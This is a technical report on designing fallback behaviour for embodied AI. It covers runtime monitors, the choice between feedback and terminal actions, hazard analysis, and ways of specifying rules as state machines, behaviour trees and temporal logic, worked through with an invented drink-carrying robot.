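# Designing fallback behaviour for embodied AI: when a monitored condition should adjust a machine's operation and when it should halt it

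## What monitored conditions, feedback actions and terminal actions are

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, driverless car, drone or humanoid. One example is a warehouse robot that finds a parcel with its cameras and chooses how to grasp it. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in the field, uses the term only for systems whose learned perception and decisions run in a continuous loop with physical action. This excludes a robot arm that replays one fixed welding path.

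A machine controlled by a learned model regularly runs into situations where it should not carry on as before, such as when a person steps close, a camera fails, a motor overheats or it starts to snow. Designers decide in advance whether the machine should then keep going with some change, such as a lower speed, or whether something simpler should take full control from the learned model and bring the machine to a safe state. A machine that slows when it should have stopped can injure someone, but one that stops whenever anything is slightly off is useless and sometimes dangerous, since a car stopped on a motorway is itself a hazard.

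### The basic terms

The *nominal policy* is the controller that does the task when nothing is wrong. In a driverless car on a clear road, it is the software that steers, accelerates and brakes. The nominal policy is usually a learned model. In robots that handle objects, it is now often a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Given a view of a kitchen counter and the words "put the bottle on the rack", a VLA outputs a series of arm and gripper movements.

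A *monitored condition* is a statement about the machine, its surroundings or its software that a component checks during operation and that has a response attached. For example, a drone may check whether its battery is below 15 per cent and fly home if it is. A temperature that a machine only logs is a measurement, not a monitored condition, because it has no response attached. *Programming Robot Behaviors with Execution Management Functions* (2021) gives similar reasons for ending a robot's behaviour: the robot is not working as expected, the environment no longer meets the requirements (too little light for a camera, say), or a software process has failed. Many monitored conditions mark the edge of the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions, such as place, weather and speed, in which a system is designed to work. For example, a robotaxi built for dry city streets leaves its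 domain when snow settles.

A *runtime monitor* is the component that checks a monitored condition while the machine operates. Hello Robot's *Server Behaviors* describes a set of them on a commercial robot, which the company calls "Sentries". These background programs track conditions such as current draw and processor temperature and limit what the robot can do. For drones, Schirmer (2025) shows how aviation safety documents map to monitoring.

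It is useful to distinguish the condition from the monitor because each can fail separately, and even a perfect monitor cannot make up for a badly chosen condition. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) lists three independent ways supervision can go wrong: the condition misses the failure, the violation is detected too late, or recovery is no longer possible when it is detected.

A *feedback action* is a response that changes how the machine operates while the nominal policy keeps control and the task continues. For example, a delivery drone may lower its top speed in gusty wind and continue along its route. A *terminal action* is a response that ends the nominal policy's control and passes it to a *safe fallback*, which can be a simpler controller, a manoeuvre or a state. For example, when a driverless car's main sensor fails, a backup program may take over the steering and brakes. For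 an arm bolted to a bench, the fallback may be just locked joints.

A terminal action ends the policy's control, but it doesn't necessarily cut power or stop motion. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to make embodied AI dependable, notes that halting at once may be fine for a stationary arm but dangerous when the robot has to keep its balance, has someone riding on it, or is gripping something hot or breakable. A safe fallback can therefore involve a lot of movement, such as backing away or setting a load down.

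A response is a terminal action if it passes control of the machine from the nominal policy to a separate, simpler controller, and a feedback action if the nominal policy stays in control. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) includes pausing among its interventions, along with continuing, stopping, returning to a safe state and asking a human. A pause is a feedback action if the nominal policy itself keeps commanding "stay still", but a terminal action if a separate controller locks the joints, even if the policy gets control back two seconds later. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA to hold still, with its grip unchanged, during a forbidden task. This stop is not a terminal action, because the same network issues the holding commands.

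The *response time* is the time from a condition becoming true to the machine completing its physical response. If a robot comes to rest one second after someone steps in front of it, the response time for that stop is one second. A *false stop* is a terminal action taken when no hazard is present, such as a car braking to a halt for a life-size picture of a pedestrian on the side of a van.

### What other fields call them

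"Feedback action" and "terminal action" are not the standard names in most fields. Each field has its own words, and the matches are rough.

| Field | Feedback action | Terminal action | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robotics | Reduced speed, lower force limit | Protective stop | Standstill, with or without drive power |
| Driving | Degraded mode | Start of a minimal risk manoeuvre | The manoeuvre and the minimal risk condition it ends in |
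| Drones | Speed or height limit | Failsafe | Hover, return to home, landing |
| Runtime assurance | Safety filter modifies a command | Switch to the backup controller | Backup or safety controller |

The *minimal risk condition* in the driving row is the stable state, usually a stop in a suitable place, that an automated vehicle tries to reach when it cannot go on. The term in the 2026 UN rules is "mitigated risk condition". In the drone row, "flight termination" would be misleading as a general term because it usually means cutting the thrust on purpose, which is one drastic fallback among several.

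The terms used here are closest to those of runtime assurance, the practice of pairing a capable but unproven controller with a verified one and switching between them. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) applies runtime assurance to conversational systems. An observer program checks each reply before the user receives it. If the deviation is small, the system gives the model corrective feedback. If it is large, the system either makes the model write a new reply or uses a predefined fallback instead. Only the fallback is a terminal action in the sense used here, because in the other cases the original model still produces the reply.

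Other sources use these terms differently. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) counts degraded autonomy and restricted operating areas as "safe fallback strategies", along with requests for human help and a switch to a conservative controller. The first two would normally be feedback actions. The "fallback ladder" in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) starts with a safe stop, but on a later rung the planner tries again with a wider search. The meaning of "feedback" also varies. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), "action feedback" means signals the robot receives after it acts, such as a notice that an obstacle blocks its path.

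Some schemes use more categories. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how AI models respond to physical risk, uses six modes: proceed, refuse, clarify, constrain, recover and escalate. Constraining a task, for instance by keeping liquids away from a socket, is a feedback action. Escalating to a human is a terminal action if the human or a holding controller then controls the machine, but the mode's name does not specify whether this happens. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software platform for robots, has a similar gap. Its safety check can limit a command, replace it with a safe halt, or reject it. Limiting a command is a feedback action and a safe halt can serve as a terminal one, but rejection alone does not specify what the machine does in the meantime.

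### Why learned policies make the problem harder

A learned policy usually proposes movements without stating when they stop being valid. Most VLAs predict a run of future actions, a "chunk", from a single observation. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) distinguishes the prediction horizon, which is how many actions the model generates at once, from the execution horizon, which is how many the robot carries out before the model predicts again. The scene can change in between, and *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) notes that the model's computing delay alone can make a chunk out of date. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution*, measured the effect of the execution horizon in simulated handling tasks. A VLA that predicted 50 actions at a time succeeded in about 87% of runs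 when it took a new observation every 5 or 10 actions, in 73% when it did so every 30, and in 57% when it ran all 50. These simulated scenes contain no passers-by, so a corridor with people in it should be harder. Yet according to Xu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, developers typically pick one execution horizon by hand and keep it fixed. They found that a model's later actions draw less selectively on the current image, and that the quarter of actions with the most scattered attention had about ten times the average error of the rest. Scattered attention is therefore a usable warning sign, though the overall correlation was modest and detecting it requires access to the network's internals. One exception is the research model in *Event-Aligned Visual Action Reasoning for World Action Models* (2026), which predicts whether the robot should execute each group of actions.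 But it makes that prediction together with the actions, so it cannot account for a person who appears a moment later. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that every proposal declare its preconditions and a timeout, which suggests that proposals generally do not.

The other difficulty is that a physical action often cannot be undone. Software can cancel a transaction and restore the earlier record, but a robot that has tipped a cup has no equivalent operation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, observe that a failed attempt can break things or leave the robot in a position where its original plan no longer works. For the same reason, Cui and colleagues' scheme lets a robot attempt its own recovery only if the failure has caused no irreversible harm. Interrupting a task halfway is therefore a different problem from declining to start it, and Liu and colleagues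 found direct evidence of this in simulation. They let an ordinary VLA begin a task, then gave control to versions trained not to do that task. Some of those versions never switched on a stove when they had control from the start, but switched it on in nearly every run after an early takeover and in every run after a takeover midway. Others left the task unfinished and dropped the bottle they were holding. With one training method, the robot completed the forbidden task in only 12% of runs after takeover, but 16% of runs included a dropped object or similar incident, more than with the unmodified policy. Any response to a monitored condition has to take into account what the machine is already holding, carrying or approaching when the condition becomes true.

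### A robot carrying a hot drink

This report uses an invented robot as an example, and its figures, also invented, stay the same throughout. The robot has wheels and one arm, and it carries a hot drink along a corridor at 1.2 m/s. A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls the wheels and the arm, which holds the cup. The response delay, the time between a condition becoming true and the wheels starting to slow, is 0.4 s. The robot can brake at 0.8 m/s² without spilling the drink, or at 2.0 m/s² with a spill. People may walk towards it at 1.6 m/s.

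At speed *v*, with delay *t* and braking rate *a*, the robot travels *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. The person keeps walking during that time, so the gap between them must be larger than the robot's stopping distance.

| From 1.2 m/s | Braking at 0.8 m/s² (no spill) | Braking at 2.0 m/s² (spill) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the delay | 0.48 m | 0.48 m |
| Distance while braking | 0.90 m | 0.36 m |
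| Time until standstill | 1.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Distance the person walks meanwhile | 3.04 m | 1.60 m |
| Gap used up in total | 4.42 m | 2.44 m |

Suppose one monitored condition is "a person is in the corridor ahead, less than 6 m away", and the response is a speed limit of 0.6 m/s. The runtime monitor is a small program that reads distances from a laser scanner. Someone comes round the far corner and walks towards the robot. When the gap falls below 6 m, the condition becomes true. The wheels begin to slow at the gentle rate 0.4 s later, and after another 0.75 s the robot is down to 0.6 m/s, with the person about 3.0 m away. The VLA has steered the whole time and the drink is still in the cup. The person moves aside, they pass each other, and the limit goes back up to 1.2 m/s. The speed limit was a feedback action, and it also left the robot room to stop if the person had kept coming, since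 a stop without a spill from 0.6 m/s uses only 2.31 m of the gap.

A second condition is "a person is in the robot's path, and the gap is too short to stop without a spill". This time the robot is rolling at 1.2 m/s when someone steps out of a door 3 m ahead and walks towards it. A stop without a spill needs 4.42 m, so the condition is true at once. The response is a terminal action. A simple braking program takes control of the wheels from the VLA and brakes at 2.0 m/s², while the arm locks in place. The VLA may keep producing movement commands, but none of them reaches a motor. One second after the person appeared, the robot has stopped 0.56 m away from them, even if they never slowed down. With gentle braking, the two would have met while the robot was still moving at about 0.6 m/s. The braking program and the standstill it leads to are the safe fallback, but the hard stop spills a hot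 drink about half a metre in front of the person.

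## Listing the conditions to monitor and writing them down

A designer finds the conditions to monitor through a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a machine could cause harm. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps for machines that act without direct human control. This University of York method ends in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the machine is safe enough for a stated use. Its steps produce most of the material for a list of monitored conditions, though no single step is dedicated to writing that list.

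### From hazards to assumptions

The analysis starts with the operational design domain, which Hawkins and colleagues call the operational domain model. The hard part is deciding how detailed it should be. For an office robot, they consider "walls" and "doors" too coarse, because a laser scanner may not detect a translucent door. For a shuttle bus among pedestrians, "people" is too coarse because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly rejects labels like "indoor operation" and recommends naming the permitted payloads, tools, objects, distances to people, communication conditions and supervision.

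This level of detail matters for the drink-carrying robot, whose figures assume that people approach at no more than 1.6 m/s. Suppose a child runs towards it at 3 m/s. A gentle stop from 1.2 m/s takes 1.9 s, and in that time the child and the robot would together cover 7.08 m, more than the 6 m at which the speed limit starts. The designer therefore needs different thresholds, unless children are outside the domain and something keeps them out of the corridor.

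Next, the designer breaks each operating scenario into steps and marks the points where the machine has to choose an action. At each point, the designer writes down what is actually there, what the software has registered and what the machine could do, and works out the outcome of each combination. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a robot with an object in its path can carry on, slow down, go round or stop. Carrying on leads to a collision whether or not the software has registered the object, and stopping may block the way. Needless caution also counts as a hazard, because a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there may be hit from behind.

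A hazardous scenario in this method combines a situation, a state of the environment and a decision. For example, the robot is carrying a drink along the corridor, a person is ahead, and the robot keeps its speed. The scenario doesn't include why the robot kept its speed, so the designer looks for possible reasons to identify the conditions to monitor. The scanner may have missed the person, the VLA may have used an old image, or the wheels may have failed to slow. In each case, one of the designer's assumptions was false, and a runtime monitor can often check that assumption.

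Some causes only become visible once the design is more detailed. For early designs, Hawkins and colleagues recommend a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts apply a fixed set of guide words to each element and ask what could deviate. For a camera system, "less" could mean that it detects fewer people than are there, and "part of" could mean that it detects only part of an object. They suggest adding two guide words for autonomous machines, "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". A frozen camera that keeps sending the same sharp picture of an empty corridor would be an example of "erroneous but credible". Once the designer has chosen the parts, analysts use a failure modes and effects analysis to go through the known ways each part can fail. One of their examples is a shuttle whose cameras work poorly in strong, low sunlight, so it may drive too close to the footpath.

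The list should also include the assumptions behind the fallback, which are easy to overlook because the fallback is so simple. The drink robot's braking program depends on the tyres delivering 2.0 m/s². If a wet floor halves that, the robot needs 1.6 s and 1.20 m to stop, and a person walking towards it covers 2.56 m in that time. The total is 3.76 m, so someone who steps out 3 m ahead is no longer safe, although every component is working as designed. The fallback also needs power for the brakes and a response delay of no more than 0.4 s.

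The last step is to turn each assumption into something a component can check, but many assumptions have no dedicated sensor. The robot can't detect that the floor is too slippery for a hard stop until it makes one, because gentle braking at 0.8 m/s² would not reveal that only 1.0 m/s² is available. The designer could instead use a proxy, such as the cleaners' schedule. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that uses its wiper sensor as a proxy for rainfall. The wipers switch to rapid at a lower rainfall than the car's limit, so the proxy triggers before the limit is reached. They also recommend margins. For example, a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h might simply use a limit of 12 km/h.

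### The five-part record

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists five things that a designer should specify for each monitored condition:

- the assumption or constraint that the monitor checks
- the signal it uses, and how often that signal updates
- the threshold or decision rule that marks the assumption as no longer valid
- the response and its deadline
- who or what has the authority to confirm or resolve the event

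The table shows this record for five conditions of the drink robot, with the choice between adjusting and halting already made. The new figures are invented, like the earlier ones.

| Condition | Assumption | Signal and update rate | Threshold | Response and deadline | Who resolves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person nearby | The robot can stop for anyone ahead without a spill | Laser scanner distance, 10 per second | Person in the corridor ahead, less than 6 m away | Speed limit of 0.6 m/s, reached within 1.15 s | The monitor, after 2 s with nobody ahead within 7 m |
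| Camera frames stale | The VLA is acting on the present scene | Age of the newest frame, 20 checks per second | More than 0.5 s | Braking program takes over: gentle stop within 1.9 s, arm locked | A staff member, once frames are fresh |
| Grip slipping | The cup stays still in the gripper | Fingertip slip sensor, 100 per second | Cup moves more than 2 mm | Tighter grip within 0.1 s; at the third slip, gentle stop within 1.9 s | The monitor for two slips, then a staff member |
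| Battery low | The robot can reach the charger from anywhere | Battery gauge, 1 per second | Below 30% | Finish this delivery, then drive to the charger; on the way within 5 minutes | The monitor, at full charge |
| No progress | The VLA is getting closer to finishing the delivery | Remaining distance, 1 per second | Less than 1 m closer after 30 s | Braking program takes over: gentle stop within 1.9 s, then a message to staff within 5 s | A staff member |

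Filling in the cells forces the designer to check that the values are consistent. The robot's 0.4 s response delay includes the wait for the next scan. At ten scans a second, that wait is at most 0.1 s, but at two scans a second it could be 0.5 s and miss the 0.4 s deadline before any program has run. The threshold also has to leave room for error. A gentle stop needs 4.42 m, so the 6 m threshold leaves a margin of 1.58 m. The robot and a walking person close that distance in 0.56 s, so the monitor can miss five scans in a row and still leave just enough room for a gentle stop.

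With a 0.5 s threshold for stale frames, the wheels start to slow 0.9 s after the last image, when a person could be 2.52 m closer than that image showed. The designer can accept this only because the laser scanner detects people separately. If the same computer fault could stop both the scanner program and the cameras, the threshold would need to be shorter.

The "who resolves it" column prevents rapid switching between states. If the speed limit ended as soon as the gap rose above 6 m, a person standing at about that distance could make it switch on and off several times a second. Hawkins and colleagues call this "flip-flopping" and suggest keeping the machine in the cautious state for a minimum period. The 7 m and 2 s in the first row are there to prevent flip-flopping. The column also rules out an automatic restart when stale frames, a third slip or no progress leads to a stop that only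 a staff member may lift.

Gradual decline is worth recording as well as single events. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends watching for signs such as repeated replanning or more frequent interventions by a safety filter. If the grip slips once on nearly every trip, the gripper pads are probably worn, even though no single slip breaks a rule. A weekly count of slips, with its own threshold and response, would catch this. Detecting decline in the learned policy itself needs specialised detectors.

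To look for gaps, a designer can sort the conditions by how much of the operation they cover. Schirmer (2026), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, sorts rules for drones into five levels: a single part, a system of several parts, the whole aircraft, the mission and the operation. A rule for a single part could require the laser scanner to deliver at least one valid measurement a second. A rule for the operation could require the drone to start a safe landing within 30 s when an emergency helicopter enters its airspace. The drink robot's table has no rules at this highest level, such as one for a fire alarm, when a robot standing in a corridor could block people trying to leave.

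### Three ways to make the list executable

A table is good for review, but a robot needs rules that software can run or check. The three common forms are state machines, behaviour trees and temporal-logic formulas. Here is one rule written in each: if the newest camera frame is more than 0.5 s old, the robot comes to a standstill within 1.9 s and stays there until a staff member releases it.

A *state machine* is a set of states, one of which is active at a time, and a set of conditions for moving between them.

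```
carrying --[frame age > 0.5 s]--------------------> braking
braking  --[speed = 0]----------------------------> held
held     --[staff release AND frame age <= 0.5 s]-> carrying
```

The VLA controls the robot only in the "carrying" state. Fresh frames alone do not restart the robot, because it cannot leave the "held" state until staff release it.

A *behaviour tree* arranges conditions and actions under nodes that determine what runs next. A signal called a tick passes through the tree many times a second, from left to right (top to bottom in the text below). A Sequence node runs its children in order and fails as soon as one fails. A Fallback node tries its children in order until one succeeds or is still running.

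```
Fallback
  Sequence
    Condition: newest frame is at most 0.5 s old
    Condition: no stop is waiting for a staff release
    Action:    VLA carries the drink
  Action: brake gently, lock the arm, hold
```

When the frame gets too old, the first condition fails, so the Sequence fails and the Fallback node moves on to braking. The VLA stops receiving ticks and no longer controls the robot. The second condition is easy to forget, but without it the tree would return control to the VLA on the first tick after a fresh frame arrived, before anyone had checked the robot. The braking action has to set this condition to false, and only the staff release may set it back to true.

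*Temporal logic* adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", F[0, 1.9] means "at some moment within the next 1.9 s", and X means "at the next step".

```
G ( frame_age > 0.5  ->  F[0, 1.9] speed = 0 )
G ( held AND NOT release  ->  X held )
```

The first formula contains the deadline, which the other two forms leave out, but the formulas don't specify how to stop the robot. A monitor can check the formulas while the robot runs, or a program can try to build a controller that satisfies them.

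Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues (2021), in *A Toolchain to Design, Execute, and Monitor Robots Behaviors*, combined the first two forms. A behaviour tree selects what a service robot does, and state machines act as monitors by reading the messages between the tree and the robot's components. Below 30% battery, the robot abandons its trip, drives to a charging station and waits for a person to plug it in. Under a separate rule, the battery must never fall below 20%. The team left a gap of 10 percentage points because they assumed that about 10% of the charge would get the robot to the charger from any position.

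The team tested both rules in simulation. In one test they planted a bug in the component that checks whether the battery is above 30%, so that it reported "yes" at any level above 20%. With the battery at 25%, the robot kept driving to its destination, and the monitor detected the violation. This is a good reason to write a rule down twice, because the tree itself was correct and a review of it would have missed the bug. However, the monitor and the tree used the same battery reader. If that reader had reported 60% on a nearly empty battery, both would have failed.

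The rule in this test required a robot below 30% to "eventually" go to the charging station. Schirmer explains that such rules are a problem for monitors because a monitor observes only the run so far, and the robot could still go to the charger later. The monitor can therefore report at most "presumably false", never a definite violation. The simulated monitor did report a violation, so it must have applied some cut-off that the written rule lacks. A deadline in the record, such as "within 5 minutes", removes the ambiguity.

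Schirmer's *temporal behaviour trees* combine behaviour trees with temporal logic. They keep the tree structure but replace the action in each leaf with a formula. The tree then describes a correct run, and software can check a flight log against it. In the thesis's main example, a drone lands on a ship in four steps: it moves into position, holds that position relative to the ship, moves above the touchdown point and descends. A timeout node can contain this whole tree, and a Fallback node can contain the timeout node and a contingency. This gives the rule "land within *t* seconds or activate the contingency". Many robots already run on behaviour trees, so their developers can add such rules without starting again.

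Formulas can also give a number, where a plain rule gives only yes or no. The number, called *robustness*, is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when the run violates it, and its size shows by how much. For the rule "the gap is always at least 4.42 m", the robustness is the smallest value of (gap − 4.42 m) during the run. If the closest anyone comes is 6 m, the robustness is +1.58 m. If someone steps out 3 m ahead, it is at most −1.42 m. A designer can use robustness to find the near misses in a month of logs that contain no violations.

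Formal languages can make a monitor's code much shorter. Schirmer wrote a monitor for the rule that a drone's altitude must start rising within one second of a climb command. It took three lines in RTLola, a language for writing monitors, compared with about forty lines of ordinary code, including a separate timer thread that is easy to get wrong. But Schirmer points out that no single language covers every kind of rule and that most of the tools are academic. Precise definitions can also contain mistakes. An earlier definition of the timeout node allowed a 30-step run to pass the rule "*a* within 10 steps, then *b* within 10 steps" even though *b* came at step 25. Schirmer's revised definition rejects that run.

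A small robot can reasonably use a behaviour tree or state machine for its responses and formulas for the few rules with strict deadlines.

### Faults in finished lists

A controller can satisfy every rule on the list and still get stuck. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) studies supervisors, the programs that choose which of a robot's skills to run next. A synthesis tool built these supervisors from temporal-logic specifications, which consist of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the supervisor must meet whenever those assumptions hold. A specification is *realizable* if a supervisor that satisfies it exists.

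One of their simulated robots had to take bread and butter from a kitchen to a dining table. The tool found the specification realizable and produced a supervisor, but that supervisor could enter a three-state loop in which the robot repeatedly tried to place an item and never moved to another location. The team had added a flag that stayed on after a failed move until a later move succeeded, and assumed that a flagged move would eventually succeed. The supervisor could make this assumption false by never retrying the move. Once an assumption is false, the supervisor no longer has to reach the goal, so the endless loop counts as correct.

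To catch such cases, Conner and colleagues built an auditor that searches every reachable state of the finished supervisor for dead ends and for loops from which no path leads to the goal. They recommend a different way of specifying retries, without the flag. It was the only variant that produced executable supervisors in all six comparisons with both encodings they tried. An audited supervisor may still never finish, because the recommended specification lets the robot retry for ever if a skill keeps failing, and the auditor accepts loops that the robot could leave but might not. The drink robot therefore needs its "no progress" condition whatever method produced its controller.

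The same audit is easy to do by hand on a small design, and the three-state machine above fails it. If the camera breaks permanently, the frames never become fresh, so the robot can't leave "held" and stays in the corridor. The "held" state needs another exit, such as a staff switch that unlocks the wheels so someone can push the robot away.

**Conflicting responses.** Two conditions can be true at once and require incompatible responses. Five conditions make ten pairs, which a designer can check one by one, but twenty make 190. Some pairs are harmless. If two speed limits apply, for example, the robot follows the lower one. Other pairs need a ranking. If a cup is slipping, the robot should move gently, but if a person steps out 3 m ahead, it should brake at 2.0 m/s². Protecting the person has to come first, even though the hard stop may throw the cup out of the gripper. Similarly, stale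 frames should stop the robot, but a low battery should send it to the charger, and it needs the VLA to drive there. The stop comes first, and the message to staff should mention the battery.

The pair "person nearby" and "no progress" is less obvious. If two people stand talking in the corridor, the VLA rightly waits, but after 30 s the robot stops and calls staff unnecessarily. Pausing the timer while a person is ahead fixes this, but the pause needs a limit too, because the scanner software could mistake a coat stand for a person and keep the robot there all night.

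Behaviour trees have a built-in way to set priorities. A Fallback node runs a child only when all the children to its left have failed, so their order sets their priority. In a state machine, two transitions can become possible at once, and the designer has to specify which one takes priority. With formulas, contradictory requirements can make the specification unrealizable, but the synthesis tool reports this before the robot moves.

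**Conditions with no response.** A missing response is hard to notice because the monitor appears to work. In Colledanchise and colleagues' other test, they set the battery to 10%, and the monitor for the 20% rule correctly moved to its "failure" state. The toolchain's monitors warn the user, but this one triggered no further action by the robot. The robot was already heading for the charger because of the 30% rule, possibly without enough charge to get there. A fuller record would add a response, such as pulling over to the side of the corridor while the motors still have power. A record can also omit the condition for a hazard entirely. Hawkins and colleagues guard against this by requiring a separate argument, for each hazardous scenario, that the safety requirements deal with it.

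According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, monitors can fail through incomplete coverage, old data, wrong thresholds, interrupted service or too many alerts, and the designer has to specify what happens when they do. Suppose the drink robot's scanner program crashes just after measuring a clear corridor. If other programs keep using its last result, the robot will drive at full speed towards anyone who appears. A better rule is for the braking program to stop the robot if no scan arrives for 0.3 s. In that time, the robot and a walking person get 0.84 m closer, which is less than the 1.58 m to spare at the 6 m threshold.

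The scanner and braking programs should both run on the robot, because safety-critical protection has to keep working when a remote service or the building's wireless network fails. The braking program can also crash, and a common solution is a simple timer circuit in the wheel controller that applies the brakes unless the program resets it every 0.1 s. The timer needs a rule too, for instance that the robot tests it at every start-up and does not drive if the test fails.

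## Deciding whether a condition should adjust operation or halt it

*Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) sets minimum requirements for the minimal risk manoeuvre, in which an automated vehicle brings itself to a minimal risk condition. The standard covers the manoeuvre from beginning to end, but not the decision to begin it. According to its scope statement, many cases can trigger the manoeuvre, and the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them. The final draft does contain a clause on triggering conditions, but it shares a page with five other clauses.

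Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons for starting the manoeuvre and sorted them into three groups: something stops the vehicle from driving properly within its operational design domain (a sensor fault, a lost radio link, flash ice), the vehicle reaches the edge of that domain, or something happens that its designers never considered. Sorting by cause helps make the list complete, but the cause alone doesn't determine the right response. Local heavy rain is on the list, but a car could reasonably slow down in one downpour and pull over in another. A sensor fault could mean one dirty camera out of eight or the loss of the only laser scanner. Kröger and Brettin conclude that the manoeuvre might not be the solution for every abnormal event.

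Designers can more usefully classify conditions by how they affect the machine's ability to keep operating. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles classify faults this way. A vehicle must "respond safely" to a fault that does not significantly compromise the driving system's performance, and it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre after a failure that prevents the system from driving. The rules leave a gap for faults that significantly compromise performance without preventing driving. Losing one of two forward radars is probably such a fault. The designer has to decide how to handle these cases, which include many of the difficult conditions a robot monitors.

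### Five questions, in order

A designer can put the following questions to each condition. "Halt" here means a terminal action and "adjust" means a feedback action.

1. Does the condition invalidate something that the adjusting controller itself relies on? If so, halt.
2. Can harm arrive before an adjustment takes effect? If so, halt.
3. Is the harm severe or irreversible? If so, adjust only if the machine can still halt later.
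4. Has the machine already tried the adjustment and failed? If so, halt.
5. Is stopping itself dangerous here? If so, find a fallback that does more than stop, or act earlier.

A feedback action leaves the nominal policy in control, so it works only if the policy's inputs are still good. If a driverless car's estimate of its position is wrong by two metres, slowing to half speed still leaves it in the wrong lane. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that immediate fallback may be necessary when the machine loses trusted state (it no longer has a reliable estimate of where it or its load is), control authority (the motors or brakes no longer follow commands) or safety-critical sensing. For minor uncertainty, the paper suggests a second look or a lower speed.

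Partial losses are harder to judge. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) rate how much of each necessary layer, such as sensing, computing, power or braking, survives a fault, and take the lowest rating as the vehicle's remaining capability. Suppose a fault leaves sensing at 80% and braking at 50%, so the remaining capability is 50%. If slow driving needs 60% and a roadside stop needs 40%, the car has to stop at the roadside. Ferreira and Fallahi also check sensing in each direction, because a car with good sensing overall may have lost its view to one side, which it may need to reach the hard shoulder. The thresholds in their example are illustrative, and they expect real ones to come from requirements, simulation, testing or the vehicle's safety case.

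The same question explains why vehicle rules are so strict at the edge of the operational design domain, since nobody has shown that the policy works outside it. The EU rules require a minimal risk manoeuvre at the edge. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the standard ISO 34503 also permits a handover to a person who is ready to take control. But the manufacturer defines the domain, so the car need not halt in snow if the team has tested it in snow at a lower speed and recorded this as a second, narrower domain. The EU rules also require the vehicle to anticipate leaving its domain, which gives it time for a feedback action such as taking an earlier exit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a degraded mode needs its own explicit limits, so defining it as the same task done more slowly is not enough.

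The designer compares the time until harm with the time the adjustment needs to physically take effect. For the drink-carrying robot, slowing gently to 0.6 m/s is quick enough when a person is 6 m away, but not when someone steps out 3 m ahead. For some conditions, even a halt comes too late, which means the threshold is in the wrong place and the designer has to find an earlier warning sign or lower the normal speed.

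The more severe a possible harm is, the less doubt the designer can accept, and the more important it is that an adjustment leaves a later halt available. But a possible severe harm does not by itself justify a halt. The drink robot could scald someone at any point in its trip, so if it halted for every possible scald, it could never complete the trip. The standard is stricter once a failure has happened. Cui and colleagues require human intervention when harm is irreversible, damage is continuing or no reliable remedy exists. They also require the robot to verify the result of a successful recovery before it resumes normal work.

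**Failed adjustments.** If an adjustment doesn't help, the designer's assumption about the cause was probably wrong. For example, a robot may slow down on the assumption that dust is blurring its camera image, when the lens has cracked. The designer should fix the number of attempts in advance, because each one can add contact, wear and delay. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes an escalation ladder for autonomous systems in settings such as supply chains and power grids. When a signal crosses a hard threshold, the system narrows its permitted actions. If the breach persists, the system reverts to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person has to authorise further commitments. China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, contains a similar step for cars that may ask a person to take over. If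 that person does not respond, the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

Some machines can't safely freeze. Gao and colleagues point out that a legged robot may fall if it stops mid-stride. If the nominal policy is no longer reliable, a simpler controller should still take over, but it has to complete the step. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems in continuous compliance with regulation, has the machine reach a "safe intermediate state" before it gives up more authority, for example by returning a patient to a supported position. However, it allows an immediate power cut when its hard safety limits are breached, whatever the machine is doing. That exception is risky for a robot lifting a patient, because without power it might drop them.

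Kröger and Brettin warn that stopping a car can leave it above the accepted level of risk, especially in a motorway lane. A remote operator may then have to choose between leaving the car there and moving it in a faulty state, neither of which is acceptable. They suggest restricting where the car may drive so that a minimal risk manoeuvre always ends at an acceptable level of risk. On a stretch of road with nowhere acceptable to stop, no response chosen at the moment of failure can fully solve the problem.

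### The expected-loss rule

The questions leave some conditions undecided, mainly those where an adjustment would work in time but might not be enough. For these, the designer can choose the action with the lowest value of

*p*·*L* + *C*

where *p* is the probability that the hazard is real, *L* is the loss that remains if it is real and the machine takes this action, and *C* is the cost of the action itself. The machine incurs *C* whether or not there is a hazard. All losses and costs need the same unit, which could be money or an agreed points scale. The value of *p* depends on how common the hazard is and how often the detector is wrong.

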